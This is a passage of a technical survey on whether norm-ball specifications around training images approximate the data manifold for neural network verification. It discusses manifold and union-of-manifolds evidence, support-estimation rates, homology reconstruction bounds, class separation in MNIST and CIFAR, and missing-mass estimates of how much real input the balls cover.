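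The evidence still supports the modest conclusion that digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. But knowing the dimension of a set isn't enough to determine which images belong to it. For example, a flat 14-dimensional sheet containing only images of static has the same dimension as a 14-dimensional surface of digits.

### One surface or several

If k is the number of ways an input can vary, there is little reason to expect the same k everywhere. For example, an 8 has more parts that can change than a 1. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) propose that the support of image data consists of separate pieces, each with its own dimension. They suggest that one can gradually turn any 2 into any other 2 with every image along the way still a 2, whereas turning a 2 into an 8 would probably pass through images that are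 neither.

Brown and colleagues tested indirectly for separate pieces, using networks that turn random noise into images. Such a network is a continuous function, so it maps a connected region of noise to a connected set of images. If the real classes are disconnected, a single network for all of them must also generate some images in the gaps. They compared one network for all classes with a separate network for each class, using the same total computation, and scored how closely the generated images matched real ones (lower is better). On MNIST, separate networks improved the score from 19.1 to 13.5. Splitting the images at random instead raised it to 23.7, so the gain didn't come just from having more networks.

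Results on other datasets were less clear. For photographs of house numbers, the random split scored slightly better than the split by class, though the class split's scores varied widely between runs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, splitting by class worsened the score from 145 to 210. Brown and colleagues attribute this to having too few images per class, and grouping the images by similarity instead did improve the score. Their estimates of dimension also differed widely between classes in every dataset except the house numbers.

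This is reasonable evidence that one surface of constant dimension is the wrong model for images. It is weaker evidence for gaps between classes, because a narrow bridge of rare, ambiguous digits connecting two classes could produce similar scores. Separate smooth pieces may not be the right model either, since *Topological Singularity Detection at Multiple Scales* (2022) reports singular structure in image data, meaning places that don't look like a smooth surface however closely one examines them.

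### Text and token embeddings

Text has no pixel values that can vary smoothly, but a language model divides it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Robinson and colleagues tested whether the embeddings in GPT2, Llemma7B, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B could lie on a manifold. For each token, they counted the other tokens within distance r and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. On a manifold without strong curvature, the slope should be constant and equal to the manifold's dimension, so they treated a statistically significant change of slope as evidence against a manifold.

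All four models failed this test at some tokens. Robinson and colleagues also tested a weaker hypothesis, which allows the dimension to fall as r grows, just as a rope looks three-dimensional close up and one-dimensional from far away. GPT2, Llemma7B and Mistral7B failed that test too. A failure means the set either has an irregular point or curves very sharply, and the test does not distinguish between the two.

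Researchers have not settled on one response. The central hypothesis of *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) is that the embeddings lie on a smooth, connected manifold. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) assumes only that small neighbourhoods lie near one or a few manifolds, and cites the token results as a reason for caution. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) similarly holds that the representations have useful local structure even if no single smooth manifold contains them. This local view fits Robinson and colleagues' results better than the hypothesis of a single smooth manifold.

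Strictly speaking, a vocabulary's embeddings are a finite set of points and therefore a zero-dimensional manifold. The dispute is about a hypothetical continuous set from which the tokens are sampled. Settling it wouldn't determine which texts a verifier should cover, because nonsensical texts use the same token embeddings as sensible ones. The embeddings also differ between networks. Llemma7B and Mistral7B have identical vocabularies, but the irregularities in their embeddings differ significantly.

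### Why more data would not supply a definition

Infinitely many sets contain all 70,000 images in MNIST. They include the set of just those images, the set of every possible pixel grid, the union of balls of any radius around the images, and the dataset plus a single grid of static. Choosing one of these sets over the others requires a further assumption, such as a limit on how sharply the manifold M bends.

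A sample also can't show whether an input is impossible or only rare. If none of 70,000 independent draws falls in a region chosen in advance, the usual 95% upper limit on that region's probability is still about 3 in 70,000. For a bank that reads a million digits a day, that is up to about 43 digits a day.

Collecting more data lowers this limit, but some properties of a distribution stay undecidable however much data there is. *On standardness* (Cholaquidis, Moreno and Pateiro-López, 2025) proves that no procedure for deciding whether a distribution has a density is guaranteed to settle on the right answer for every distribution as the sample grows. Moving a billionth of the probability onto a single image is enough to leave a distribution without a density, and a million samples would almost certainly show no sign of the change. Defining M by a density threshold therefore means assuming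 that a density exists, which data can't confirm.

They prove the same about whether the support is solid throughout or has parts with no interior, such as a surface or a curve. They also cite an earlier proof that no finite sample is enough to determine whether the support of a density has zero reach. Fefferman and colleagues avoid that question by fixing a minimum reach in advance. Under such assumptions, a growing sample can approximate the support more and more closely, but the number of points needed rises steeply with the dimension.

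*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that writing the missing definition by hand would be circular. Engineers use machine learning because they can't write down what makes an image a seven, but verifying the resulting network requires that same description. If someone did write ten formulas, one for each digit, that were true of exactly the right pixel grids, the formulas would together be a perfect classifier. The network would then be useful only if it were faster or smaller. The ACAS Xu networks, for instance, are much smaller than the original lookup table.

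The argument is weaker for the manifold as a whole than for each class, because a formula that recognised digits without identifying which digit each one was would not replace the classifier. But the formula would still have to separate digits from letters, scribbles and static. People normally solve that kind of problem by training another network, which would need its own specification. Some researchers accept a learned description anyway, such as the patterns of neuron activity that Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*.

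Geng and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual balls around training points are also a learned specification, produced by a "simple but extremely overfitted" algorithm that generalises only a small distance beyond each data point.

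## How balls around training points approximate the data manifold

For a dataset X of images x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, the specification built from these balls is short:

for every i from 1 to n and for all x, ‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε implies class(f(x)) = yᵢ.

This specification repeats the local robustness requirement for each training image, with the dataset's label as the correct answer. It covers the union of balls, X^ε, which contains every x within ε of at least one training image. As before, every pixel of x must lie between 0 and 1.

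### The manifold and the tube around it

X^ε can approximate either the data manifold M or the tube M^ε, which contains every input within ε of some point of M, whether or not that point is in the dataset. If M is a circle of radius 1 in the plane and ε is 0.1, the tube is a ring with inner radius 0.9 and outer radius 1.1.

These sets differ enormously in size if M is a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the input space. Such a surface has no volume, just as a line on paper has no area, but every ball does. A point picked uniformly at random from a ball around a training image therefore has probability zero of lying on M. Taken literally, Cordeiro and colleagues' rule that a specification should cover only inputs on the manifold would exclude almost every input in the balls.

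One defence of the balls is that they are a convenient way to cover M, and the extra inputs do no harm if the network passes. But if it fails, the counterexample can easily be off M, and the engineer doesn't know whether any input on M fails too. A more convincing defence is that M^ε is the right target, because robustness concerns slightly altered inputs, and an attacker's altered digit may well be off M but within ε of it. The rule should then allow any input within ε of M.

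How well X^ε matches the tube depends on how densely the training images cover M. Suppose they all lie on M, and let h be the gap, the smallest distance such that every point of M is within h of a training image. Then, for any ε of at least h,

M^(ε−h) ⊆ X^ε ⊆ M^ε.

The first inclusion holds because each point of M is within h of a training image, so any input within ε − h of that point is within ε of the image. The second holds because every ball has its centre on M. If h is 0.2, for example, a proof for balls of radius 0.3 shows that the network tolerates changes of up to 0.1 at every point of M, including digits that nobody has collected. This assumes that each point of M has the same label as a training image within 0.2 of it.

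If ε is smaller than h, some points of M lie outside every ball. The radius therefore has to cover the gaps between training images as well as allow for perturbations. The radii in common use come from experiments with adversarial attacks, which concern only perturbations. Nobody can compute h from the dataset alone, because h depends on the points of M that are missing from the dataset.

### An estimator from 1980

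Statisticians studied unions of balls long before anyone verified neural networks. Research on estimating a distribution's support from samples goes back to the early 1960s, according to Vu, Bachoc and Pauwels (2020) in *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function*. Some early estimators used the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the samples. The convex hull suits only convex supports, and the support of digit images isn't convex, since the average of an upright 7 and a slanted 7 is a faint double image. Devroye and Wise proposed the union of balls for non-convex supports in 1980. One application is anomaly detection, where an observation outside every ball is flagged, whereas a robustness specification built from the same balls requires nothing of that observation.

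The estimator works only if the radius shrinks at the right speed as the sample grows. *Boundary Estimation from Point Clouds* (Calder, Park and Slepčev, 2021) summarises Devroye and Wise's conditions. The error is the probability that a random input falls in exactly one of two sets, the true support and the union of balls. Since the distribution puts no probability outside its support, this is the chance that a new input misses every ball. As the sample size n grows and the radius εₙ tends to zero, the error tends to zero in probability if εₙ shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/d), and with probability 1 if εₙ shrinks more slowly than (log n / n)^(1/d). Under the first condition, the expected number of samples within εₙ of a typical point grows without limit, because it is proportional to n·εₙᵈ.

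This error ignores how far a missed input is from the nearest ball and how far the balls stick out beyond the support. The Hausdorff distance depends on both. For two closed, bounded sets A and C, it is the smallest r such that every point of A is within r of C and every point of C is within r of A. If one possible digit is at distance 3 from the union, the Hausdorff distance is at least 3, however rare that digit is. Calder and colleagues report that Cuevas and Rodríguez-Casal later proved that under certain smoothness conditions this distance shrinks in proportion to (log n / n)^(1/d), and that this rate is the best possible for this estimator.

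The necessary radius also depends on how thinly the distribution spreads its probability. Cholaquidis and colleagues give the guideline that ε should exceed

[2 log n / (n·c·ω_d)]^(1/d),

where ω_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The constant c must be small enough that every sufficiently small ball centred in the support has probability at least c times its volume. If the support has sharp spikes, or some inputs are very rare, c is small and the balls must be larger. An engineer can't check that a suitable c exists, because Cholaquidis and colleagues also prove that no finite sample can settle it.

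For images, the exponent 1/d makes these results almost useless. With d = 784, the expression (log n / n)^(1/d) is 0.989 for 70,000 images and 0.981 for 70 million, so a thousand times as much data reduces the error by less than 1%. But this version of the theory assumes that the support has volume in all 784 dimensions. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the same counting argument gives an exponent of 1/k, and with k = 14 a thousandfold increase in data reduces the error by about 37%. A more elaborate estimator, the r-convex hull, roughly doubles the exponent to 2/(d + 1), but Vu and colleagues warn that it may be difficult to compute in many dimensions.

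*Optimal rates of convergence for persistence diagrams in Topological Data Analysis* (2013) points out that the balls don't improve on the bare list of samples in Hausdorff distance. The list is already within h of every point of the support, and larger balls can only add points further away. The balls help when error is measured as a volume or a probability, because a finite list has no volume and misses almost all of the support. A specification needs this improvement because it is meant to apply to inputs outside the dataset.

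Verification is a search for the worst input, and a union of balls can also be hard to optimise over. Vu and colleagues note this difficulty and propose a set defined by a single polynomial inequality instead. Verifiers avoid the difficulty by treating each ball as a separate problem.

### When the union has the right shape

A union of balls can converge to the support and still be misleading in its details. *Estimation of surface area* (2020) counts the separate pieces of a set that a straight line passes through. Replacing the set with the union of balls doesn't generally give the right count, even as the sample grows. Getting the shape right requires stronger conditions, which Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger (2004) provided for smooth surfaces in *Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples*.

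Their conditions use the reach τ from the previous section, the distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the surface. Suppose that M is a smooth, bounded surface without edges and that the samples lie exactly on it. If

1. every point of M is within ε/2 of a sample, and
2. ε is less than √(3/5)·τ, or about 0.77τ,

then the union of balls deformation retracts onto M. This means that one can shrink the union continuously onto M while leaving the points of M in place. The union therefore contains M and has the same number of separate pieces and the same holes. Condition 1 prevents breaks between neighbouring balls, and condition 2 prevents balls on different parts of the surface from merging.

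*Tight Bounds for the Learning of Homotopy* (Attali, Dal Poz Kouřimská and colleagues, 2022) relaxed the original conditions by letting the radius vary separately from the gap. For exact samples from a smooth surface, some radius gives the right shape whenever the gap is at most (2 − √2)τ, or about 0.59τ, compared with 0.39τ in the original theorem. For more general sets, which may have different dimensions in different places, the limit is (√2 − 1)τ, or about 0.41τ. This second limit is the relevant one for digits if Brown and colleagues are right that image data consist of pieces with different dimensions. Attali and colleagues also constructed sets and samples just beyond these limits for which no radius works, which proves that the limits can't be improved in general. If the samples can be as far from M as the gap is wide, the limit falls to 0.17τ, so data with that much sensor noise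 need much denser samples for the guarantee to hold.

None of these theorems helps if the reach is zero, as it is for any set with a sharp corner or a crossing. For example, two crossing lines have zero reach because points arbitrarily close to the crossing can be equally far from both lines. The previous section described evidence of such irregular places in image data. *Topological and Geometric Reconstruction of Metric Graphs in R^n* (2019) cites a result that allows some of these sets by replacing the reach with a less restrictive quantity, the weak feature size.

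Even where the reach is positive, a single sharp bend can make it tiny. In an example from *Sampling and homology via bottlenecks* (2020), a method based on the reach needs a gap below 0.00048. A method that depends only on the radius of the narrowest passage between two parts of the set, which is 0.069, recovers the pieces and holes with a gap about 144 times as large.

The theorems also use L2 balls, whereas image specifications usually use L∞ boxes. In L2 distance, the corner of a box in 784 dimensions is 28 times as far from the centre as the middle of a face is. Boxes around different parts of M can therefore merge when L2 balls of the same radius would stay apart.

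A robustness specification requires only that the balls cover M and that balls with different labels do not overlap. An extra hole in the union doesn't matter if it contains no point of M.

### Two classes on two circles

Suppose M consists of two circles in the plane with the same centre. The inner circle has radius 1 and contains all inputs of class "inner". The outer circle has radius 1.5 and contains all inputs of class "outer". The dataset has n evenly spaced points on each circle, at the same angles on both. We measure distance in the L2 norm.

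The points on each circle furthest from the data are halfway between neighbouring samples. On the inner circle, these points are 2 sin(π/2n) from the nearest sample, so the balls cover the circle when ε is at least that large. The outer circle has 1.5 times the radius, so covering it requires ε ≥ 3 sin(π/2n). The circles are 0.5 apart, so balls of different classes do not overlap when ε is below 0.25. At exactly 0.25 they touch, and the specification requires both labels at the point of contact.

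With n = 20, covering the inner circle takes balls of radius about 0.157, and the outer circle about 0.235, so any ε from 0.235 up to 0.25 works. With n = 10, the required radii are 0.313 and 0.469, both above 0.25, so no ε works. An engineer with only ten points per class would have to either leave parts of the circles uncovered or make contradictory demands.

The smallest n that works is 19. The shape theorems require a larger n, because their guarantees must hold for every surface with the same reach. The reach here is 0.25, since a point halfway between the circles has a nearest point on each. The last row of the table uses a rule from *Computing the homology of basic semialgebraic sets in weak exponential time* (2017), which requires ε to be more than three times the Hausdorff distance between the samples and the set, and less than half the reach.

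| Condition | Largest gap allowed | Points needed per circle |
|---|---|---|
| Balls cover both circles, and classes stay apart | 0.250 | 19 |
| Attali and colleagues, smooth surfaces | 0.146 | 33 |
| Niyogi and colleagues | 0.097 | 49 |
| Three times the distance, half the reach | 0.042 | 114 |

Real data are not evenly spaced. If the points fall at random, each circle needs about 130 of them, rather than 19, for a 90% chance that balls of radius just under 0.25 cover both circles. Random points leave some gaps much wider than average, and the balls must be large enough to cover the widest one. The same effect produces the logarithm in Cuevas and Rodríguez-Casal's rate.

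In this example, stretching each ball along its circle would cover more of the gaps without approaching the other class, because the gaps run along the circles and the other class lies in the perpendicular direction. *Learning Algebraic Varieties from Samples* (2018) proposes ellipsoids stretched in this way for recovering shapes from data. Orienting them requires knowing the direction of the surface at each sample, which the paper estimates from polynomial equations fitted to the data.

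### More dimensions need far more points

Halving the radius of the balls multiplies the number of points needed by about 2ᵏ, the same scaling used to estimate k. For k = 14, the older estimate for MNIST, this factor is 16,384, so 70,000 images would become more than a billion. For k = 35, the corresponding estimate for CIFAR-10, the factor is about 3.4 × 10¹⁰. The later estimates of 7 to 13 for MNIST give factors from 128 to 8,192, so the amount of data an engineer would need depends heavily on which estimate of k is right.

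Those factors concern the effect of a smaller radius. The theorem of Niyogi and colleagues also gives a total for samples drawn uniformly at random from M. *Learning Algebraic Varieties from Samples* states a simplified version for surfaces of up to 17 dimensions and balls of radius τ/4. Let V be the k-dimensional volume of M and let β = 16ᵏV/τᵏ. If

n > β·(ln β + k + ln(1/p)),

the union has the right pieces and holes with probability at least 1 − p. For a four-dimensional surface with reach 1 and volume 1,000, a 90% guarantee takes about 1.59 billion points. The same formula gives roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ points for a 14-dimensional sphere of radius 1, which is about as simple as a closed surface of that dimension can be.

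These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and the two circles show how much such results can overestimate the number of points needed. Training data also don't come from a uniform distribution. People write ordinary sevens far more often than odd ones, so the widest gaps will tend to be among unusual digits, where new examples accumulate most slowly. Better theorems could reduce the totals but not the factor of 2ᵏ, which follows from how much of the surface a small ball can cover.

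### Distances between classes

The gap is unknown for real images, but we can compute the distance between training images with different labels. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) computed this L∞ distance for four datasets, using exact nearest-neighbour search. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains larger photographs from selected classes. The last column gives half the smallest such distance, which is the radius at which the first two balls with different labels meet.

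| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Balls first meet at ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

At the usual radii, the balls around these training images don't conflict, apart from a handful of flawed images. The margin for MNIST looks especially wide, partly because it is measured in L∞ distance. Digits are mostly black and white, so two of them reach a distance of 0.737 if a single pixel has ink in one and not in the other. Two sevens written by different people usually differ like this too, so small balls around training images of the same class may not meet either.

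The radius ε must also stay below 0.5, however well separated the classes are. A grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is within 0.5 of every possible image, so at ε = 0.5 every ball contains it, and the specification requires it to have all ten labels at once.

Yang and colleagues proved that if inputs from different classes are separated by at least 2r, there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust to any perturbation smaller than r. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An input from class y is at distance 0 from y and at least 2r from every other class. Moving it by less than r keeps it within r of y and more than r from the others, so its classification doesn't change.

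This existence proof requires the distance to each whole class, including inputs nobody has collected. The dataset-wide specification is much easier to satisfy. A program that stores the training images and returns the label of the nearest one satisfies it for every ε below the value in the last column of the table. A program can therefore pass by pure memorisation, which fits Geng and colleagues' description of the balls as overfitted.

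Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets rather than the underlying distributions. As a dataset grows, neither the smallest distance between classes nor the gap h can increase. On the two circles, more data help because the gap tends to zero while the classes remain 0.5 apart. If the classes touch, as handwritten ones and sevens probably do, the distance between them also tends to zero, so any fixed radius eventually produces a conflict.

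Later work considers classes that overlap. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given distribution, and it is above zero when the same input can have different labels. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) uses it to derive an upper limit on certified robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier gets right with a proof of robustness. Spreading each input over a ball increases the overlap between classes. This is compatible with the 2020 measurements, because overlap confined to rare inputs may not appear in a carefully selected dataset. But because such overlap can be missed, separation between training images is weak evidence that a robust and accurate classifier exists for every image a camera will capture.

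### Duplicate images and wrong labels

The flawed images matter to a specification even though there are few of them. In SVHN, Yang and colleagues found one image that appeared twice with different labels, and one very noisy image. They removed these three examples, out of 73,257, before computing the distance of 0.094. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two other very noisy images.

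If an image appears twice with different labels, the specification requires f to give two answers to the same input. No network can do that, so the specification is false whatever the radius. It is also false if two images with different labels are at most 2ε apart, because the point halfway between them is in both balls. A verifier that checks the specification as one claim will correctly report that it fails, but this result gives no information about the network. Checking each ball separately is more informative, because the contradiction then affects only the balls involved.

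A wrong label on an isolated image is harder to notice. If someone labelled a clear 7 as a 1 and no correctly labelled 7 is within 2ε of it, the specification contains no contradiction but requires the wrong answer throughout that ball. A network then has to misclassify the image to pass, for example by memorising the wrong label.

Afzal and colleagues compare the network's answers with its own answer at xᵢ, which removes some of these problems. Wrong labels no longer matter, and duplicates become harmless because a network gives identical images the same answer. But a network that is consistently wrong around xᵢ also passes, so the engineer has to measure accuracy separately.

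Another remedy is "adversarial pruning", which Yang and colleagues describe from earlier work. It removes training examples until the remaining classes are at least 2r apart, which makes the specification satisfiable for any ε below r. However, it deletes genuine borderline images along with the mistakes, so the specification may exclude a badly written 7 that resembles a 1, even though the network will still receive similar digits.

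## How much of the real input falls inside the balls

Deleting borderline digits makes the covered region smaller, but even the full dataset may cover very little. Coverage can mean the share of the tube's volume that lies inside the union of balls, or the probability that the next input lands in a ball. The two values can differ widely because inputs don't spread evenly over the tube.

### The share of the tube's volume

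Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, derived an upper limit on the share of volume in L2 distance, using three steps. Let V_m = π^(m/2) / Γ(m/2 + 1) be the volume of a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions, where Γ extends the factorial, so Γ(j + 1) = j! for whole numbers j.

1. Each ball has volume V_d·εᵈ, so n balls have at most n times that volume. Overlaps can only reduce the total.
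2. At every point of M, attach a ball of radius ε that extends only in the d − k directions perpendicular to M. For a curve in ordinary space, these are flat discs threaded on the curve like beads. If ε is below the reach, they don't meet. The tube contains all of them, so its volume is at least vol(M)·V_(d−k)·ε^(d−k), where vol(M) is the k-dimensional volume of M itself, such as the length of a curve.
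3. Dividing the first volume by the second gives

vol(X^ε) / vol(M^ε) ≤ n · (V_d / V_(d−k)) · εᵏ / vol(M).

Step 2 is approximate on a curved surface because some kinds of bending make the tube slightly smaller. When d − k is large, the error is negligible compared with the numbers below.

Suppose M is a flat 14-dimensional patch with sides of length ε in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images, and n is 60,000, the size of MNIST's training set. Then vol(M) = ε¹⁴, so the last factor is 1. The ratio V₇₈₄/V₇₇₀ is π⁷ / (386 × 387 × … × 392), or about 2.24 × 10⁻¹⁵. Multiplying by 60,000 gives 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the balls cover at most one part in 7 billion of the tube.

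Yet 60,000 points are more than enough to cover the patch itself. Halving each side divides the patch into 2¹⁴ = 16,384 cells. If there is a training point at the centre of each cell, every point in the cell is within 0.94ε of it. The balls then contain all of M but almost none of the tube.

This happens because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. Half the volume of the part of the tube directly above the patch, in the directions perpendicular to it, is more than 0.9991ε from the patch. By Pythagoras's theorem, a ball contains an input at that distance only if the ball's centre is within about 0.042ε of the point on the patch directly below the input.

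Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also proved a lower limit on how many balls it takes to fill the tube around a flat patch. For this patch, the limit is about 4.5 × 10¹⁴, even if the balls can be placed anywhere. The limit grows roughly in proportion to (d − k)^(k/2), whereas the number needed to cover the patch itself doesn't depend on d. If the centres must lie on the patch, no finite number is enough, because an input exactly ε above the patch is within ε of only one point on it.

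These figures depend heavily on k. With k = 7, the low end of one later estimate for MNIST, the same calculation gives an upper bound on coverage of 0.28% instead of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Volume also understates how much protection the balls give. Suppose a specification covered every input within 0.99ε of the patch. The missing 1% of the radius would hardly matter in practice, but the specification would cover only about 0.04% of the volume directly above the patch, because 0.99⁷⁷⁰ is about 0.0004. The 16,384 balls in the example cover everything directly above the patch up to a height of 0.35ε. A proof for those balls therefore guarantees robustness there up to about a third of the intended distance, which is much more useful than the volume figure of one part in 7 billion implies.

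### Networks trained on the balls

A network may also give correct answers outside the balls. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore compared a learner whose answers are guaranteed only inside the balls with a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the same kind of data, which gives each input the label of the closest training point.

In their example, two classes lie on parallel k-dimensional patches a distance 2 apart, and the balls have radius 1, the largest radius at which balls of different classes don't overlap. If an input is at height ε < 1 above its own patch, and the nearest training point is at distance δ from the point on the patch directly below it, then the input is √(ε² + δ²) from that training point.

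- The input is inside the ball if √(ε² + δ²) ≤ 1, which means δ ≤ √(1 − ε²).
- The nearest-neighbour classifier only needs this training point to be closer than any point on the other patch, which is at least 2 − ε away. That allows δ up to 2√(1 − ε).

The gap allowed for the nearest-neighbour classifier is larger by a factor of 2/√(1 + ε), which is always more than √2. Since the number of points needed grows like 1/δᵏ, the learner that relies on balls needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many points, which is 128 times as many for k = 14. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, restate this result with an unspecified constant factor, which is safer because the size of the smallest cover is only roughly proportional to 1/δᵏ.

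They tested the idea on two flat squares, each 20 by 20 and 2 apart, in spaces of increasing dimension. The training set had 450 points on a grid, enough for balls of radius 1 to cover both squares. The test points were at the centres of the grid cells, as far from the training points as possible. They used adversarial training, in which an attack looks for misclassified inputs in each ball and the network learns from them. Changes smaller than 1 to the test points still easily fooled the network, and the change needed shrank as the codimension grew. Larger training sets of 1,682 and 6,498 points helped, especially when the codimension was low.

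The nearest-neighbour classifier made no mistakes with only 450 points, but the setup suits it. If both squares have the same grid, its boundary runs exactly halfway between them, which is the best place. The experiment is stronger evidence that training on balls can leave errors just outside them than that nearest-neighbour classifiers are generally better.

In another experiment, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained ordinary networks to separate two concentric circles, then measured the angle between each successful adversarial change and the directions perpendicular to the circle. In the plane, 88% of the changes were within 10 degrees of perpendicular, compared with about 11% of random directions. At codimension 500 the figure was 93%, but this is much weaker evidence because almost every random direction in a space that large is also within 10 degrees of perpendicular.

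On MNIST, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared a nearest-neighbour classifier with a network adversarially trained for L∞ changes of up to 0.3. Attacks of size 0.5 designed against the network reduced its accuracy to zero, while the nearest-neighbour classifier still labelled 78% of the same images correctly. But an attack designed against the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it and not the network, so neither method was more robust overall. Some of the images that fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier had begun to look like other digits. The network still classified one of them as a 0 with 91% confidence, although Khoury and Hadfield-Menell say most people would call it an 8.

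### Boxes instead of round balls

Most image specifications use L∞ distance, and the volume argument doesn't carry over directly to it. Suppose that M is a flat, axis-aligned patch where the first k coordinates vary and the other d − k are fixed, and that the boxes of radius ε around the training points cover M.

Take any input q directly above the patch and within ε of it. Its first k coordinates are those of some point p on M, and its other coordinates differ from the fixed values by at most ε. Because the boxes cover M, some training point x is within ε of p in each of the first k coordinates. In the remaining coordinates, x has the fixed values, so q is within ε of x in every coordinate and lies in the box around x.

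The boxes thus cover everything directly above the patch, whatever the codimension. This is because the L∞ distance is the larger of the distance along the patch and the height above it, whereas the L2 distance combines the two into a longer one. The tube also extends slightly past the patch's edges, and covering that rim requires some training points on the edges and corners. A grid that includes these points and has a spacing of at most 2ε covers the whole tube.

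A single box covers everything directly above the 14-dimensional patch with sides of length ε, and boxes at its 16,384 corners also cover the rim. Larger patches require too many points. If the sides have length 1 and ε is 0.1, each box covers a fifth of each side, so covering the patch takes 5¹⁴, or about 6.1 billion, boxes. With 60,000 boxes, at most 0.001% of the patch is covered.

Boxes can cover very little of the tube when the patch is tilted. Uniformly grey images with brightness from 0.3 to 0.7 form a diagonal line in the space of images, because all 784 pixels change together. With ε = 0.1, two boxes centred on the greys 0.4 and 0.6 cover the whole line. The tube has 1 + 784 × 0.4/0.2 = 1,569 times the volume of one box, so the two boxes cover only 0.13% of it. Many images in the tube fall outside both boxes because their darkest and brightest pixels are nearly 0.2 apart, so they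 are within 0.1 of only a narrow range of greys, which includes neither 0.4 nor 0.6. For L2 balls that just cover a long line, the limit from Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula is about 4.5%, so boxes can cover a smaller share of the tube than L2 balls when the line is tilted.

Real digits probably resemble the greys more than the aligned patch, since moving or thickening a stroke changes many pixels at once. So the codimension likely matters for L∞ specifications too, but how much depends on the shape of M.

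### The chance that a new input lands in a ball

Volume gives every point in the tube equal weight, but a bank's scanner produces some digits far more often than others. The probability that the next input lies outside every ball is therefore more relevant to normal operation, and it can be estimated without knowing M.

Suppose that n training inputs and one new input are independent draws from the same distribution. Call a point isolated if none of the other n points is within ε of it. The new input lies outside all n balls exactly when it is isolated. Because all n + 1 points come from the same distribution, the order in which they arrived makes no difference, and each is equally likely to be isolated. Hence

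expected chance that a new input is uncovered = expected share of isolated points among n + 1.

For example, five inputs might have a single coordinate each, at 0.10, 0.15, 0.40, 0.42 and 0.90, with ε set to 0.1. Only 0.90 has no other input within ε, so the estimated chance that a new input falls outside the balls is 1 in 5. Five points are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the method is the same for 60,000 images.

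An engineer with a particular dataset wants to know how much it covers. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) analyses this problem, with handwritten digits as one example. The share of isolated points among the n training inputs is used to estimate the uncovered probability. It overestimates by at most 1/n on average, and its root-mean-square error is at most √(7/n), which is 1.1 percentage points for 60,000 images. This error limit holds for every distribution and any number of dimensions. The method extends the Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing's team used in wartime codebreaking to estimate the chance of meeting something new.

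Coverage can depend on luck, as one of Maurer's examples shows. Nearly all inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 in a very large number of dimensions, and a rare input lies at its centre. Two random points on the sphere are usually about 1.41 apart, so balls of radius ε = 1.2 cover everything if the dataset happens to include the centre and almost nothing otherwise. No method can reliably predict the average coverage over all possible datasets here, but the share of isolated points gives the right answer for each dataset. No point is isolated when the centre is present, and nearly all are when it is absent.

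Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2025), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, prove more generally that the estimate works for any set built from the data, provided the set doesn't depend on the order of the points and barely changes when one or two of them are removed. They warn that the estimate can fail if the draws are not independent. In video from a car, for example, consecutive frames are nearly identical, so few of them are isolated, and the estimated coverage would be very high even if the car had only ever driven down one street.

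We can also limit the uncovered probability in advance. Suppose we divide M into N pieces, each so small that any two points in it are within ε of each other. A new input can be uncovered only if its piece contains no training point. For a piece with probability p, the chance that the new input lands in it and none of the n training points do is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most 1/(e·n), where e is about 2.718. Adding up the pieces gives a limit of N/(e·n). *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) states this limit with N as the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover M. That limit is too low, because two points in such a ball can be 2ε apart. For example, one ball around the centre covers all of Maurer's sphere, but the balls around the training points in most datasets cover almost none of it.

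This limit doesn't involve the codimension, but it is useful only for enormous datasets. For the aligned 14-dimensional patch with sides of length 1 and ε = 0.1, N is 10¹⁴, and the limit stays above 100% until n reaches about 3.7 × 10¹³.

### Distances between real digits

For MNIST, measurements by Geng and colleagues suggest that the isolated share is close to 100%. In 2022, they compared a test image of a 1 with its nearest training image, which was 0.5294 away in L∞ distance. They also found an altered image, only 0.2 away from that training image, that the network classified as an 8. A ball around the training image large enough to reach the test image would therefore also contain the adversarial example, and verification would fail. In 2024, they discussed the example again and put the number of training images of a 1 at 6,000.

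The adversarial example at 0.2 shows a weakness of one network, and better training might remove it. The distance of 0.5294 is a more basic problem, because boxes that reached this test image would need a radius above 0.5. As the previous section explained, no network can satisfy a specification with boxes that large.

The same problem affects other digits. Geng and colleagues reported in 2024 that the smallest distance between MNIST images with the same label is above 0.5, and Yang and colleagues found that training images with different labels are even further apart. Every training image is therefore isolated at any radius up to 0.5, so the estimated chance that a new digit falls outside the boxes is 100%. Geng and colleagues also reported in 2022 that neighbourhoods of training images cover 0% of test images. If none of MNIST's 10,000 test images is covered, the usual 95% upper limit on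 coverage is about 0.03%.

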